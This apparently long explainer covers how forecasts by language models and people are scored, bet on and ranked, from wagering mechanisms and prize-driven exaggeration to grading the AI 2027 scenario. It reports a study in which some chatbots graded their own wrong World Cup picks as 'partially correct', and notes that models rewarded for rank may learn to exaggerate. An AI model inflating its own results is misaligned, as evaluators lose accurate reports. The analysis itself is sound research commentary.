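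A deeper objection is that careful forecasters shouldn't want to bet against each other at all. If B is willing to sell at 55 cents, B may know something A doesn't, so A should lower its forecast. Under the no-trade theorem, players who start from the same beliefs, update them rationally and know this about one another never make a zero-sum bet. Lambert and colleagues reply that people do bet, because they start from different beliefs, are overconfident or reason imperfectly. All three could apply to language models. Still, if A would lower its forecast to 60% after learning B's, its expected gain of 0.045 was too high.

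### WALLA: stakes that depend on the expected lead

In weighted-score wagering, a player who expects to beat the average gains by staking as much as the rules allow, and one who expects to do worse should stake nothing. The stakes therefore reveal little about how much better a player expects to do. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) designed a mechanism called WALLA so that stakes would show this and could be used as weights when combining several models' forecasts.

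A model that stakes w receives

w × (s − b − k × w),

where s is its own score, b is a benchmark calculated only from the other models' forecasts and stakes, and k is a constant that the organiser chooses. The last term works as a fee that grows with the square of the stake. If the model expects to beat the benchmark by L, its expected payment is wL − kw², which is highest at w = L/(2k). Doubling the expected lead doubles the best stake, and a model that expects to do worse than the benchmark should stake nothing.

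Luo and colleagues set k to ½ in their tests, which makes the best stake equal to the expected lead. If A can correctly predict that B will forecast 40%, its expected Brier lead is 0.3², or 0.09, so it should stake 0.09. At twice that stake, the fee would equal the expected gain.

A model's own report doesn't affect the benchmark, so the model does best by reporting its true probability, even if seeing the others' forecasts would change it. Weighted-score wagering doesn't guarantee this, because the average includes the model's own score with a weight that depends on the others' stakes, and those stakes may carry information about the outcome.

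In return, WALLA gives up exact budget balance. The organiser may have to add money, but no more than 0.5 per question at k = ½, however many models take part. A larger k reduces both this limit and the stakes. The organiser must also choose as the benchmark either the others' average score, which leaves C its sure profit, or the score of their average forecast, which removes the profit but brings back the odd side effect of Chen and colleagues' solution.

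Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and trained a small additional network for each one to set the stake based on the model's internal state on a question.

In one test, eight copies of a medical model answered questions about research papers, and one copy, chosen at random each time, also received the relevant abstract. A plain average of the eight was right 67.2% of the time. Weighting by stakes raised this to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% scored by a copy that always had the abstract. The network had learned to stake a lot when a copy had the abstract and almost nothing when it didn't.

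The gains were smaller when four different models answered without extra information. On medical exam questions, the weighted forecast was right 81.2% of the time, against 79.8% for the best single model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 86.8%, while Gemma 2 alone scored 87.2%.

The forecasting test is the least convincing part because its questions are synthetic, and no test used real events that had yet to happen. Luo and colleagues wrote the questions so that a model with private evidence often becomes less confident, which is a good way to check that the stakes don't simply reward confidence. With four copies of a model, one of which had the evidence, WALLA's weighted forecast misplaced an average of 8.7 percentage points of probability. A plain average misplaced 33, and weighting by confidence misplaced 44. With twelve copies, however, WALLA's figure rose to 24.

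The learned stakes also seem to have been too high. On MMLU, all four models lost on average and would have done better to stake nothing, although Gemma 2's margin of error includes a profit. The training method probably contributed. After each question, the network learned from the stake that would have been best in hindsight, which can't be negative. Suppose a model beats the benchmark by 0.2 half the time and trails it by 0.2 the other half. Its expected lead is zero, so it should stake nothing, but the hindsight stakes average 0.1. Because of this upward bias, a positive stake doesn't show that the model's expected lead is positive. Luo and colleagues mention a related effect and regard it as a way to keep models participating.

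### A pilot with an invented currency

A much simpler approach is to tell a model it has money and ask what it would bet. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, did this with 100 maths and logic questions, which six models answered. Three other models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) saw each question and a short description of each answering model that left out its name, and predicted whether its answer would be correct.

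In the control runs, the models only answered yes or no. In the betting runs, they also started with a million LLMCoin and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. The questions came in four rounds of 25. After each round, the models received feedback on which answers had been right and, in the betting runs, how much LLMCoin they had left. Each of the three models completed three runs of each kind, for 5,400 predictions with stakes and 5,400 without.

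The betting runs were right 81.5% of the time and the control runs 79.1%, which is only weak evidence that betting helps (p = .089). Between the first round and the last, accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points in the betting runs and 2.9 in the control runs (p = .011). Part of that difference is due to the betting runs starting lower, at 75.3% against 79.4%, but they also finished higher, at 87.2% against 82.3%.

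They probably learned something quite simple. Four of the answering models were right at least 90% of the time, and the other two were right 22% and 38% of the time. Predicting that the four would always be right and the two always wrong would have scored 86.2%, better than either group. In many of the betting runs, the models gave the same prediction for a strong model on all 100 questions. The 5,400 predictions therefore contain much less information than 5,400 independent predictions would.

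Todasco considers the stakes the more important result:

| Stake | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Larger bets were right more often, so the stakes carry information. But some of this pattern arises because later rounds allowed larger stakes and the models were also more accurate by then. A run's total bets in a round could not exceed its balance, which limited the average stake in the first round to 6,667 coins. By the last round, the average balance had grown to 4.3 million coins, which allowed stakes four times as high. Comparing large and small stakes within each round would show how much of the pattern remains.

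Todasco argues that the size of a model's stake shows how confident it is, which a yes-or-no answer does not. That is true, but the models weren't asked for a probability in the control runs, so the pilot doesn't show whether betting reveals more than asking a model how sure it is. A probability would also be easier to interpret, because a bold bettor and a cautious one can stake the same amount with different levels of confidence.

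The models also did not reliably follow the rules. In three of the nine betting runs, the stakes in a round added up to about 0.2% more than the balance. A fourth model, Kimi K2 Thinking, never finished a betting run, and Todasco replaced it with Qwen.

### What a stake means to a model that loses nothing

The proofs of truthfulness assume a player who wants more money. Todasco acknowledges that the coins are fictional and that the prompts did little to convince the models that the coins mattered. Losing 40,000 coins changes only the text a model reads in the next round. A model that bets sensibly when prompted to act as an "expert gambler" may just be imitating sensible bettors in its training data. The threat of a loss therefore gives no extra reason to trust its stake as a measure of confidence. The stake can still be useful for that purpose, but only if bets with larger stakes are right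 more often.

Payments can still have consequences for a model if a developer uses them to train it. The proofs then describe what the training rewards, whether or not the model cares about money. But for training the forecast itself, the bet adds nothing to ordinary scoring. In the two-party bet, a small increase in A's report changes A's payment at a rate of y − a, which doesn't depend on B's forecast. Training A on its winnings against B therefore pushes its forecasts in the same direction as training it on the Brier score. The comparison with other models matters only for learning how much to stake, as WALLA's networks do.

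Payments can also determine how much influence a model has on a combined forecast. Luo and colleagues analyse a case in which each model stakes its whole budget on every question and the budgets serve as weights. Suppose A forecasts 70%, B forecasts 40%, and each starts with $50, so their combined forecast is 55%. If the event happens, A's budget is multiplied by 0.70/0.55 and rises to about $64, while B's falls to about $36. A's forecast then has a weight of 64% on the next question, even if losing money has no effect on how the models behave. Bayes' rule would update the probabilities that A or B is the better model in the same way, if one of them were exactly right.

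That payment rule isn't truthful, since a player can often raise its expected winnings by exaggerating. Luo and colleagues assume that the models report honestly. This is fairly safe for a model that gains nothing from its winnings and hasn't been trained on them, because it has no motive to lie, although its indifference also makes its stakes hard to interpret. The assumption is less safe if the winnings go to the developer, who can adjust the prompt or retrain the model until its reports earn more.

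## How a prize for first place distorts forecasts

In January 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked for probabilities on 71 yes-or-no questions about the coming year, and 508 people entered. His report on the results, Astral Codex Ten's *who predicted 2022*, quotes the winner, a data scientist named Ryan Kupyn, who had tried to maximise his chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. Kupyn thought other entrants were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also upset inflation and asset prices. He gave these outcomes higher probabilities than he would have given each one by itself, because "last place was no worse than second". Russia invaded and Kupyn won, but he thinks he would have done much worse than the average entrant if it hadn't.

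The entrant in eighth place, Zach Stein-Perlman, used his pseudonym to announce that he was being overconfident on purpose. According to the entry form, nobody could gain by misstating a forecast. Misstating a forecast couldn't raise an entrant's expected score, because the contest used the log score, but it could help someone who only cared about finishing near the top.

### One question left

Suppose models A and B have the same information and both put the last question of a contest at 70%. A leads by 0.05 Brier points in total. If both report 70%, they get the same score on the question and A wins. B can do better by reporting something else:

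| B's report | B's expected Brier score | B's chance of winning the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 30% |
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0% |
| 81% | 0.222 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 70% |

If B reports 81% and the event happens, B gains 0.054 on A, just enough to overtake. The overstatement lowers B's expected score by 0.012, but only first place wins the prize. If A anticipates this, it can also report 81% and keep its lead, but then B would do better to report something lower. The leader can keep its lead by matching its rival, which can overtake only with a different forecast, so neither has a forecast that is best whatever the other does.

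In 2007 Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed two forecasters who each want a good score and also a bonus for beating the other. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) summarises their result as showing that forecasters exaggerate more the more they care about rank. The paper gives an example in which one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance and the other thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so it thinks it has a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 95% instead raises that chance to 80%, because it then wins if the event happens.

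A third entrant can leave an honest forecaster with no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she can win only by reporting more than 90% or less than 10%.

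Exaggeration doesn't always hurt the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a later result by Lichtendahl and others that, under a common model of what forecasters know, a plain average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than an average of honest ones. They reply that better ways of combining forecasts outperform plain averages and can use honest reports to advantage.

### The best forecaster often loses anyway

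Even when everyone forecasts honestly, first place is a poor sign of skill. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a contest with 300 entrants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The best entrant always reported the true probability. Each of the others missed by a fixed amount, up or down at random, and this amount rose evenly from entrant to entrant, reaching 30 percentage points for the worst. The most accurate entrants never won, and the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, who missed by about 10 points on every question.

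With only two entrants, the better forecaster usually wins. In the same simulation, a perfect forecaster beats one who is off by 10 points 87% of the time. But with more rivals, it is more likely that one of them gets lucky and wins, as Aldous shows with 100 coin flips. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a total Brier score of exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random averages a slightly worse 26, but luck typically moves that total by about 1, so they beat the perfect forecaster around 15% of the time. Against ten such rivals, the perfect forecaster comes first only about 20% of the time, and against fifty it almost never does. Adding more near-perfect entrants doesn't help, because their forecasts, and so their scores, are nearly the same.

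The paradox arises only when some entrants are near-perfect forecasters. When even the best entrant was off by 15 points, better forecasters won more often, though less reliably than one might expect. Aldous also assumes that entrants' errors are independent, which he calls unrealistic because people look at the same evidence. Forecasts from models that read the same news probably differ from each other even less than people's do.

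The damage is also fairly small. An entrant who is always off by 10 percentage points has an expected Brier score only 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster's. In the simulation, the winner is usually a good forecaster, but not the best one. Real results fit this reasonably well. Superforecasters mostly earned the title by doing very well in an earlier tournament. In the 2022 contest, the median superforecaster did better than 84% of the other participants. A year later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?*, the median superforecaster was at the 70th percentile. Their earlier success reflected skill, but the typical superforecaster didn't finish near the top of these later contests.

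### Why more questions don't make everyone honest

The incentive to misreport does not always fade as a contest gets longer, although forecasters have long assumed that it does. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove this with a counterexample in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. One entrant knows whether each event has a probability of 90% or 10%, while the others know nothing and forecast 50%. However many questions there are, the informed entrant improves its chance of winning by moving its forecasts halfway towards the others, to 70% or 30%.

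With 32 questions, for example, each uninformed entrant has a total Brier score of exactly 8. To beat that, the informed entrant needs at least 23 events to go the way it expects if it reports 90% and 10%, but only 20 if it reports 70% and 30%. Hedging makes its expected score worse by 0.04 per question but makes it less likely to lose its lead through bad luck.

The gain is tiny, though. In this example, hedging reduces the informed entrant's chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000. An entrant that cared even slightly about its score would forecast honestly. The theorem shows that a long contest doesn't guarantee honest forecasts, but is only weak evidence that leaders hedge much in practice.

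More encouragingly, Monroe and colleagues also find that two entrants will be roughly honest if each thinks it has a fair chance of winning and is uncertain enough about the other's forecasts. This probably doesn't extend to a larger group of good forecasters, because each has to beat the best score among all the others, and exaggerating makes an unusually good score more likely. They think this is the usual situation in real contests. They conjecture that, with enough questions, the entrant with the highest score is still usually one of the best forecasters, even if the forecasts are distorted.

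### Contests that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest always picks the same winner for the same forecasts and outcomes, honesty can't be strictly the best strategy for every entrant. Their alternative, called ELF, picks the winner by lottery. With n entrants and one question, an entrant wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score can be 1 minus the Brier score. This is the truthful payment from bets between models, paid in lottery tickets instead of money, so honesty is again the best strategy.

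The lottery's drawback is that the winner depends heavily on chance. If A reports 70%, B reports 40% and the true probability is 70%, A wins only 54.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other truthful contest with two entrants and one question can give the more accurate forecaster a higher chance of winning.

A contest with many questions can hold a lottery on each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, this picks the best forecaster almost every time, but the contest may have to be very long. Frongillo and colleagues consider one entrant who is always right and many who are always wrong. If 99 entrants are always wrong, the perfect entrant wins each lottery with a probability of 2%, and each of the others with slightly less than 1%. After 100 questions, the perfect entrant has won two lotteries on average,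 and at least one of the others has probably won four.

Their formulas also give a number of questions that is enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the winner's expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best entrant's. With 100 entrants, that number is about 1,500 for an ordinary contest if everyone is honest, and about 440,000 for ELF. These are worst-case guarantees, so a typical contest would need fewer questions.

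Frongillo and colleagues therefore propose a compromise based on Follow the Regularized Leader, a machine learning method. The organiser still draws the winner at random but gives entrants with better total scores much better odds, and keeps any single forecast from changing those odds much. This contest needs about as many questions as an ordinary contest would if its entrants were honest, but its forecasts are only approximately honest.

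In *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the organiser scores each forecast against an estimate of the true probability instead of the actual outcome, and does not use a lottery. To get the estimate for one entrant on one question, a program finds the combination of the other entrants' forecasts that best fits the outcomes of all the other questions, then applies it to that question. In practice, the combination can be as simple as an average of the best-scoring entrants' forecasts.

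Suppose an event has a true probability of 5% and happens. A good forecaster who said 6% gets a Brier score of 0.88 in an ordinary contest, close to the worst possible score of 1. WOMAC scores the forecast against the other entrants' combined estimate, so if that estimate is 4%, the penalty is only 0.0004. Removing this kind of bad luck should make the ranking more reliable. Srinivasan and colleagues report that WOMAC scores predict performance on new questions better than ordinary scores.

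One drawback of WOMAC is its complexity. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be an equilibrium when the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities, but they have no direct proof for WOMAC, which only estimates those probabilities. The method also seems to penalise an entrant who knows something that the others don't. If the others' combined estimate is 5% and one entrant correctly says 60%, that entrant gets a penalty of 0.30 even if the event happens. In a field of bots that mostly run on the same few models, the estimate could also contain the models' shared mistakes. With only two models, the method would be close to useless, since each would be judged by the other's forecasts.

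Srinivasan and colleagues know of no significant competition that has used either ELF or the compromise, and they attribute this to the lotteries. An organiser understandably wouldn't want to tell the entrant with the best score that it lost a draw.

### Does any of this apply to models?

A language model's developer has a reason to care about winning, even if the model itself has no obvious one. Developers were already designing forecasts to win contests before language models could forecast well. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a college basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he modeled both the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

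A developer can also accidentally produce a model that exaggerates. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 that faces many questions about 2025 whose answers depend on who wins the US presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over the two possible winners, but one that assumes a particular winner does very well half the time.

For example, suppose each event has a probability of 80% if one party wins and 20% if the other does, and the election is a coin flip. The honest forecast is 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25. A model that assumes the right winner and reports 80% averages 0.16, and one that assumes the wrong winner averages 0.52. If a developer tests many versions and some happen to lean towards each party, the version at the top of the leaderboard will be one that leaned the right way, even if nobody intended this. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear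 whether current models make such consistent bets, since their forecasts on related questions are often inconsistent with each other.

Prizes that rise steeply with the score have a similar effect to a prize for first place. Metaculus's bot tournament pays in proportion to the square of an entrant's total, and the average of a squared total is the square of the average plus the variance. If luck typically moves totals by 600 points, it adds only about 1% to the expected prize of a bot that averages 5,500, but it roughly doubles the expected prize of a bot that averages 600. Weak bots therefore have much more reason to gamble than the strongest ones.

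### Training on different proper scores

Training a model on a proper score avoids the distortion caused by rewarding rank, but the choice of score still matters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events, changing only the scoring rule between copies. Each copy wrote eight answers to each question, and the training made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

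All five rules are proper, but they penalise errors differently. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%. The spherical score is another standard rule, which behaves more like the Brier score. These are the results on 965 new questions:

| Trained on | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
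| Log score | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical score | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 |

The copies trained on the Brier score and the log score each did best on the score they were trained on. But the Brier-trained copy led by only 0.0005, and most rules had a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training for the Brier and log scores with three random seeds each, the small differences in overall score weren't stable.

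The copies differed more consistently in the kinds of error they made. By a statistical model's estimate, the copy trained on the Brier score used more relevant information, while the forecasts of the one trained on the log score varied less at random. The copy trained on Beta(8,8) did worst of the trained copies, especially on calibration. That makes sense, because Beta(8,8) barely rewards a model for distinguishing 5% from 15%, and fewer than three in ten of the events happened.

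The choice of rule can matter even though all five are proper, because a model with limited training doesn't reach the best possible forecasts, and the rule influences which errors it corrects first. The rules also led to answers of very different lengths, so some of the differences may be due to the amount of reasoning. (Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software produced the questions.)

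Turtel and colleagues were careful to preserve each rule's incentives. Subtracting the group's average doesn't change which forecast is best in expectation. Rewarding only the best of the eight answers would change it, and the model would probably learn to exaggerate, as people do in a winner-take-all contest.

### Choosing the prizes and the questions

The simplest remedy is to pay every entrant by score. An organiser can use the ELF formula to divide the prize instead of drawing a winner by lottery, and honest forecasting remains the best strategy. Averaging the shares over all questions works even if the questions are related.

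The drawback is that the payments are nearly equal. If 100 entrants share $50,000, an entrant whose Brier score is 0.02 better than the others' average gets $510 instead of $500. Multiplying the differences by ten raises this to $600, but then anyone who trails by 0.1 gets nothing and can gamble without losing more. Organisers like a large first prize partly because it attracts attention, which an extra $10 for a much better forecaster won't do. This hardly matters when the organiser runs the competing models itself, because nobody has to be persuaded to enter.

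If a contest must have a first prize, its questions should be as independent as possible, so that one lucky guess about an election can't decide the winner. Giving overlapping questions less weight, as Metaculus does, helps somewhat. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that the result of any given election is uncertain in only one of them. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing entrants less of the leaderboard during the contest, since an entrant has less reason to gamble without evidence that it is behind.

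Publishing intervals next to the ranks, as Metaculus also does, lets readers see when first and tenth place are indistinguishable. Splitting the prize among everyone whose interval overlaps the winner's would only move the cutoff that entrants are trying to reach. Landgraf was aiming for the top five, and he still found it worthwhile to model his competitors.

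## Scoring predictions that partly failed or cannot be settled

In a study by Ding and colleagues, four models bet on each match of the 2026 World Cup, then received the final score and graded their own forecasts as correct, partially correct or incorrect. ChatGPT had named the wrong result as most likely in 33 of the 104 matches. It graded 55% of those picks "partially correct" and only 36% "incorrect". Claude graded 49% of its wrong picks "incorrect", Grok 61% and Gemini 86%.

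With 33 to 36 wrong picks per model, the gap between ChatGPT and Claude could be chance, but the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is too large for that. Some models also undergraded their right picks. Claude called only 68% of its right picks "correct", compared with 94% for Grok. Because models apply the same label differently, a ranking by self-awarded grades would partly measure how each model describes its own results.

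A probability forecast can still reasonably be called "partially correct". A model that gave Brazil 55%, a draw 25% and Norway 20% was less wrong if the match was drawn than if Norway won. The three-way Brier score reflects this, at 0.905 for a draw and 1.005 for a Norwegian win, and the model can't change the score afterwards.

A scoring formula is less useful when a question has no clear answer. A prediction can be partly right, or come true after the deadline. People can dispute what happened. A conditional prediction may never be tested because its condition isn't met. An organiser can deal with all of these cases, but most of the remedies change which forecast is best for a forecaster to report.

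### A bracket that one component decided

Shianifar and Faiud had ten AI assistants forecast the whole World Cup before it began, including the scores of the 72 group matches, the final order of the 12 groups and the knockout bracket. They gave partial credit for near misses. If a match ended 2–1, a model that had predicted 2–1 got 11 points, and one that had predicted 1–0 got 6 for the right winner and margin. In the knockout stage, a model earned points for each team it correctly placed in a round, from 2 per team in the first round to 12 in the final. Picking the champion earned another 20, so a model could get up to 52 points from one team.

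These are four of the ten results:

| Model | Group matches | Group standings | Knockout | Total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 254 | 248 | 242 | 744 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 264 | 192 | 717 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 268 | 255 | 68 | 591 | 6 |
| Perplexity Pro | 270 | 260 | 0 | 530 | 9 |

Across the ten models, total points had a correlation of 0.986 with knockout points and 0.055 with group-match points, because knockout points ranged from 0 to 242 and group-match points only from 246 to 270. The group stage supplied most of nearly every model's points but had almost no effect on the ranking. Each model made only one forecast, so these correlations are weak evidence about other contests.

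The winner therefore depended heavily on the points table. Before the knockout points were added, Perplexity Pro was first and GPT-5.5 Thinking was sixth. If the three components are rescaled to have the same spread, GPT-5.5 wins clearly and GPT-5.5 Thinking comes fifth. But GPT-5.5 Thinking would still have won by two points if the knockout stage had carried half as many points.

The two scores of zero (Grok had the other) are a bigger worry. The first knockout round has 32 of the 48 teams, so any two lists of 32 must share at least 16. At 2 points per team, every complete bracket earns at least 32 points under the published table. Either the software couldn't read those two brackets, or it didn't apply the table as described. The winner's score is also suspicious, because 242 out of 275 would take a nearly perfect bracket. Shianifar and Faiud have released their code, and anyone relying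 on the ranking should check it first.

One recommendation is for the organiser to recalculate the leaderboard with several reasonable points tables, chosen before the next tournament. Another is to ask the models for each team's probability of reaching each round. The organiser could then score every probability with a proper scoring rule. This would also avoid most of the trouble with brackets, in which one early mistake can spoil several later predictions.

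### Splitting a claim into parts

The same approach works for claims in ordinary prose. A forecaster might predict that a company will release a new model, cut its prices and list its shares next year. If each part has an 80% chance and the three are independent, the forecaster has only a 51% chance (0.8³) of being right about all of them.

Suppose the company does the first two and doesn't list its shares. The whole claim fails, and everyone who gave it 51% gets the same score. But one forecaster may have reached 51% by giving each part 80%, and another by giving the parts 95%, 95% and 57%. If the organiser scores the parts separately, the first averages a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.11, because the second gave a lower probability to the part that failed and higher probabilities to the other two.

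However, the probabilities of the separate parts don't determine the probability that all of them come true. If three parts each have an 80% chance, the chance of all three can be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how they are correlated. An organiser who cares about the combination should ask for that probability too. Splitting also gives the organiser a new way to influence the result, because a topic split into seven parts counts seven times as much as a topic with one, unless the scoring weights them differently.

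### Close in order, close in time

Some outcomes have a natural order, such as the quarter in which a product comes out. Suppose it comes out in the third quarter. Model A gave 80% to the second quarter and 20% to the third. Model B gave 80% to the first quarter and 20% to the third. A was closer, but both get a Brier score of 1.28 and a log score of −1.61, because neither formula depends on which wrong quarter got the 80%.

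The ranked probability score is the sum of squared errors, one for each quarter. Each error is the forecaster's probability that the event would happen by the end of that quarter, minus 1 if it had happened by then or 0 if it hadn't.

| By the end of | Truth | Model A | Model B | A's penalty | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Second quarter | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
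| Third quarter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth quarter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.64 | 1.28 |

Each row is the Brier score of a yes-or-no question, "Will it be out by then?", so the total is also proper. It gives credit for being close, and forecasters have no reason to report anything other than what they believe.

Whether being close deserves credit depends on what the forecast is for. If football results are ordered win, draw, loss, the 55/25/20 forecast for Brazil gets a ranked probability score of 0.34 when the match is drawn and 0.94 when Norway wins, a far bigger difference than under the Brier score. The ranked probability score suits someone who wants to know how strong the teams are, but not someone who bet on Brazil and loses the stake either way. Dates are harder to score this way because "never" also needs a place in the order. It usually goes after the last quarter,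 so a forecaster who said "fourth quarter" gets credit for being close even though the event didn't happen.

Early resolution causes another problem on platforms that score a forecast for as long as it stands. A question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve Yes at any time but No only after the deadline. Metaculus averages scores over the question's planned duration, and if the question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero. This annoys forecasters who were right but get a small score.

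If the organiser averages scores only over the days a question was open, forecasters can expect to score better by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a ten-day question is about an event that has a 30% chance of happening at the end of the first day and otherwise won't happen. The first day's forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only a tenth of it if it doesn't. Someone who believes 30% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 81%, on the first day. If the first day's weight is fixed at a tenth either way, the best report is 30%.

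### "Almost right"

Philip Tetlock had to deal with human versions of these excuses in his study of political experts, published as a book in 2005. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, describes how the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. When they were wrong, many said that the event had nearly happened or that they were only off on the timing.

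Tetlock recalculated the experts' scores using "fuzzy-set" adjustments, which reduced the gap between forecast and outcome when an expert claimed to have been almost right. The experts he called hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big idea, gained the most because they made such claims more often. But they generally still scored worse than the more self-critical "foxes" unless the adjustments were very generous. LeCompte notes in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, that the hedgehogs also predicted too much change.

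Giving partial credit for near misses works well as a test of whether that excuse could explain the results, but if forecasters know about the rule in advance, it encourages them to misreport their probabilities. Suppose an event that doesn't happen counts as half true because it almost did. Someone who puts its chance at 40% would then get the best expected score by reporting 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. A fair rule would also have to reduce the credit for predictions that came true but almost didn't, and forecasters rarely point those out.

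### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its first nine months in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated how fast AI was progressing compared with the scenario, because marking each missed date as wrong would have discarded most of the information. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

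In the scenario, for example, the leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, while OpenAI actually reached it in October. If we count from April, the growth took six months instead of the predicted two, so it happened at about a third of the predicted pace. (The authors put the figure at 44%, presumably using a different calculation.) On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

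The overall result of 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Other ways of averaging over categories gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the categories because 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which they consider less informative than the others. That is a sensible reason, and they published both figures, but the weighting would be more convincing if they had chosen it when they made the predictions. The choice between 65% and 84% shifts the implied date of superintelligence by about a year. The scenario reaches superintelligence about 32 months after publication, which becomes 49 months (mid-2029) at 65% of the scenario's pace and 38 months (mid-2028) at 84%.

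A pace can also be misleading when the starting point was wrong. The scenario's authors care most about "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research, and its pace came out at 17%. The blog Second Thoughts at first took this to mean that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that uplift had risen about as fast as expected, but from a lower level than the authors had believed. AI Futures Project explained that they wrote the scenario before METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools.

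For example, suppose the authors thought uplift was 1.30 at the start and predicted it would reach 1.60 by now. They later learn that it was really 1.05 at the start and has since risen to 1.35. The rise is 0.30, exactly as predicted, but measured from the original estimate of 1.30, it is only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted rise.

The same arithmetic makes early predictions look worse than later ones. A four-month delay gives a pace of 33% on a prediction due after two months and 88% on one due after 30 months. If events stay a few months behind the scenario, their pace will seem to rise every year.

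*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) graded the scenario again and found a pace of roughly 70% to 90%. Some of this increase is probably real, since revenue and valuations had grown quickly. But the update also removed older predictions where reality had been far behind, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. It left out a prediction about a Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. The largest miss was on how much the public cares about AI, as measured by a survey. The authors wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. They may well be right, but forecasters are often tempted to question a measure they chose after missing on it.

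It was not always clear what the forecasters had predicted. METR measures the length of software tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. That length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. A bet would have to use the published curve, because it is the only one the other side could have seen.

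Predictions in words were even harder to score. The scenario had coding agents taking instructions through office chat programs such as Slack. The authors judged this right in spirit but doubted that Slack was used much. The scenario also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, except where users provoked them. A chatbot then called itself MechaHitler, partly because of what users had asked it, and the authors did not decide whether this counted against the prediction.

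Forecasters who grade themselves can be too strict. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster first decided that his prediction about AI and top mathematics journals had "clearly fallen", then looked again and found the case more ambiguous. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts about AI, lists the conditions under which its author would change each grade, so readers can check later whether the author kept to them.

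A pace is useful for adjusting a forecast that is running late, which is mainly how Lifland and Kokotajlo use it, but it can't replace a score. The scenario gave one path without probabilities, so its pace doesn't show whether its authors were overconfident. To compare two models' forecasts of dates, an organiser should ask each model for a probability for each quarter and score the answers with the ranked probability score.

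### When nobody can agree on what happened

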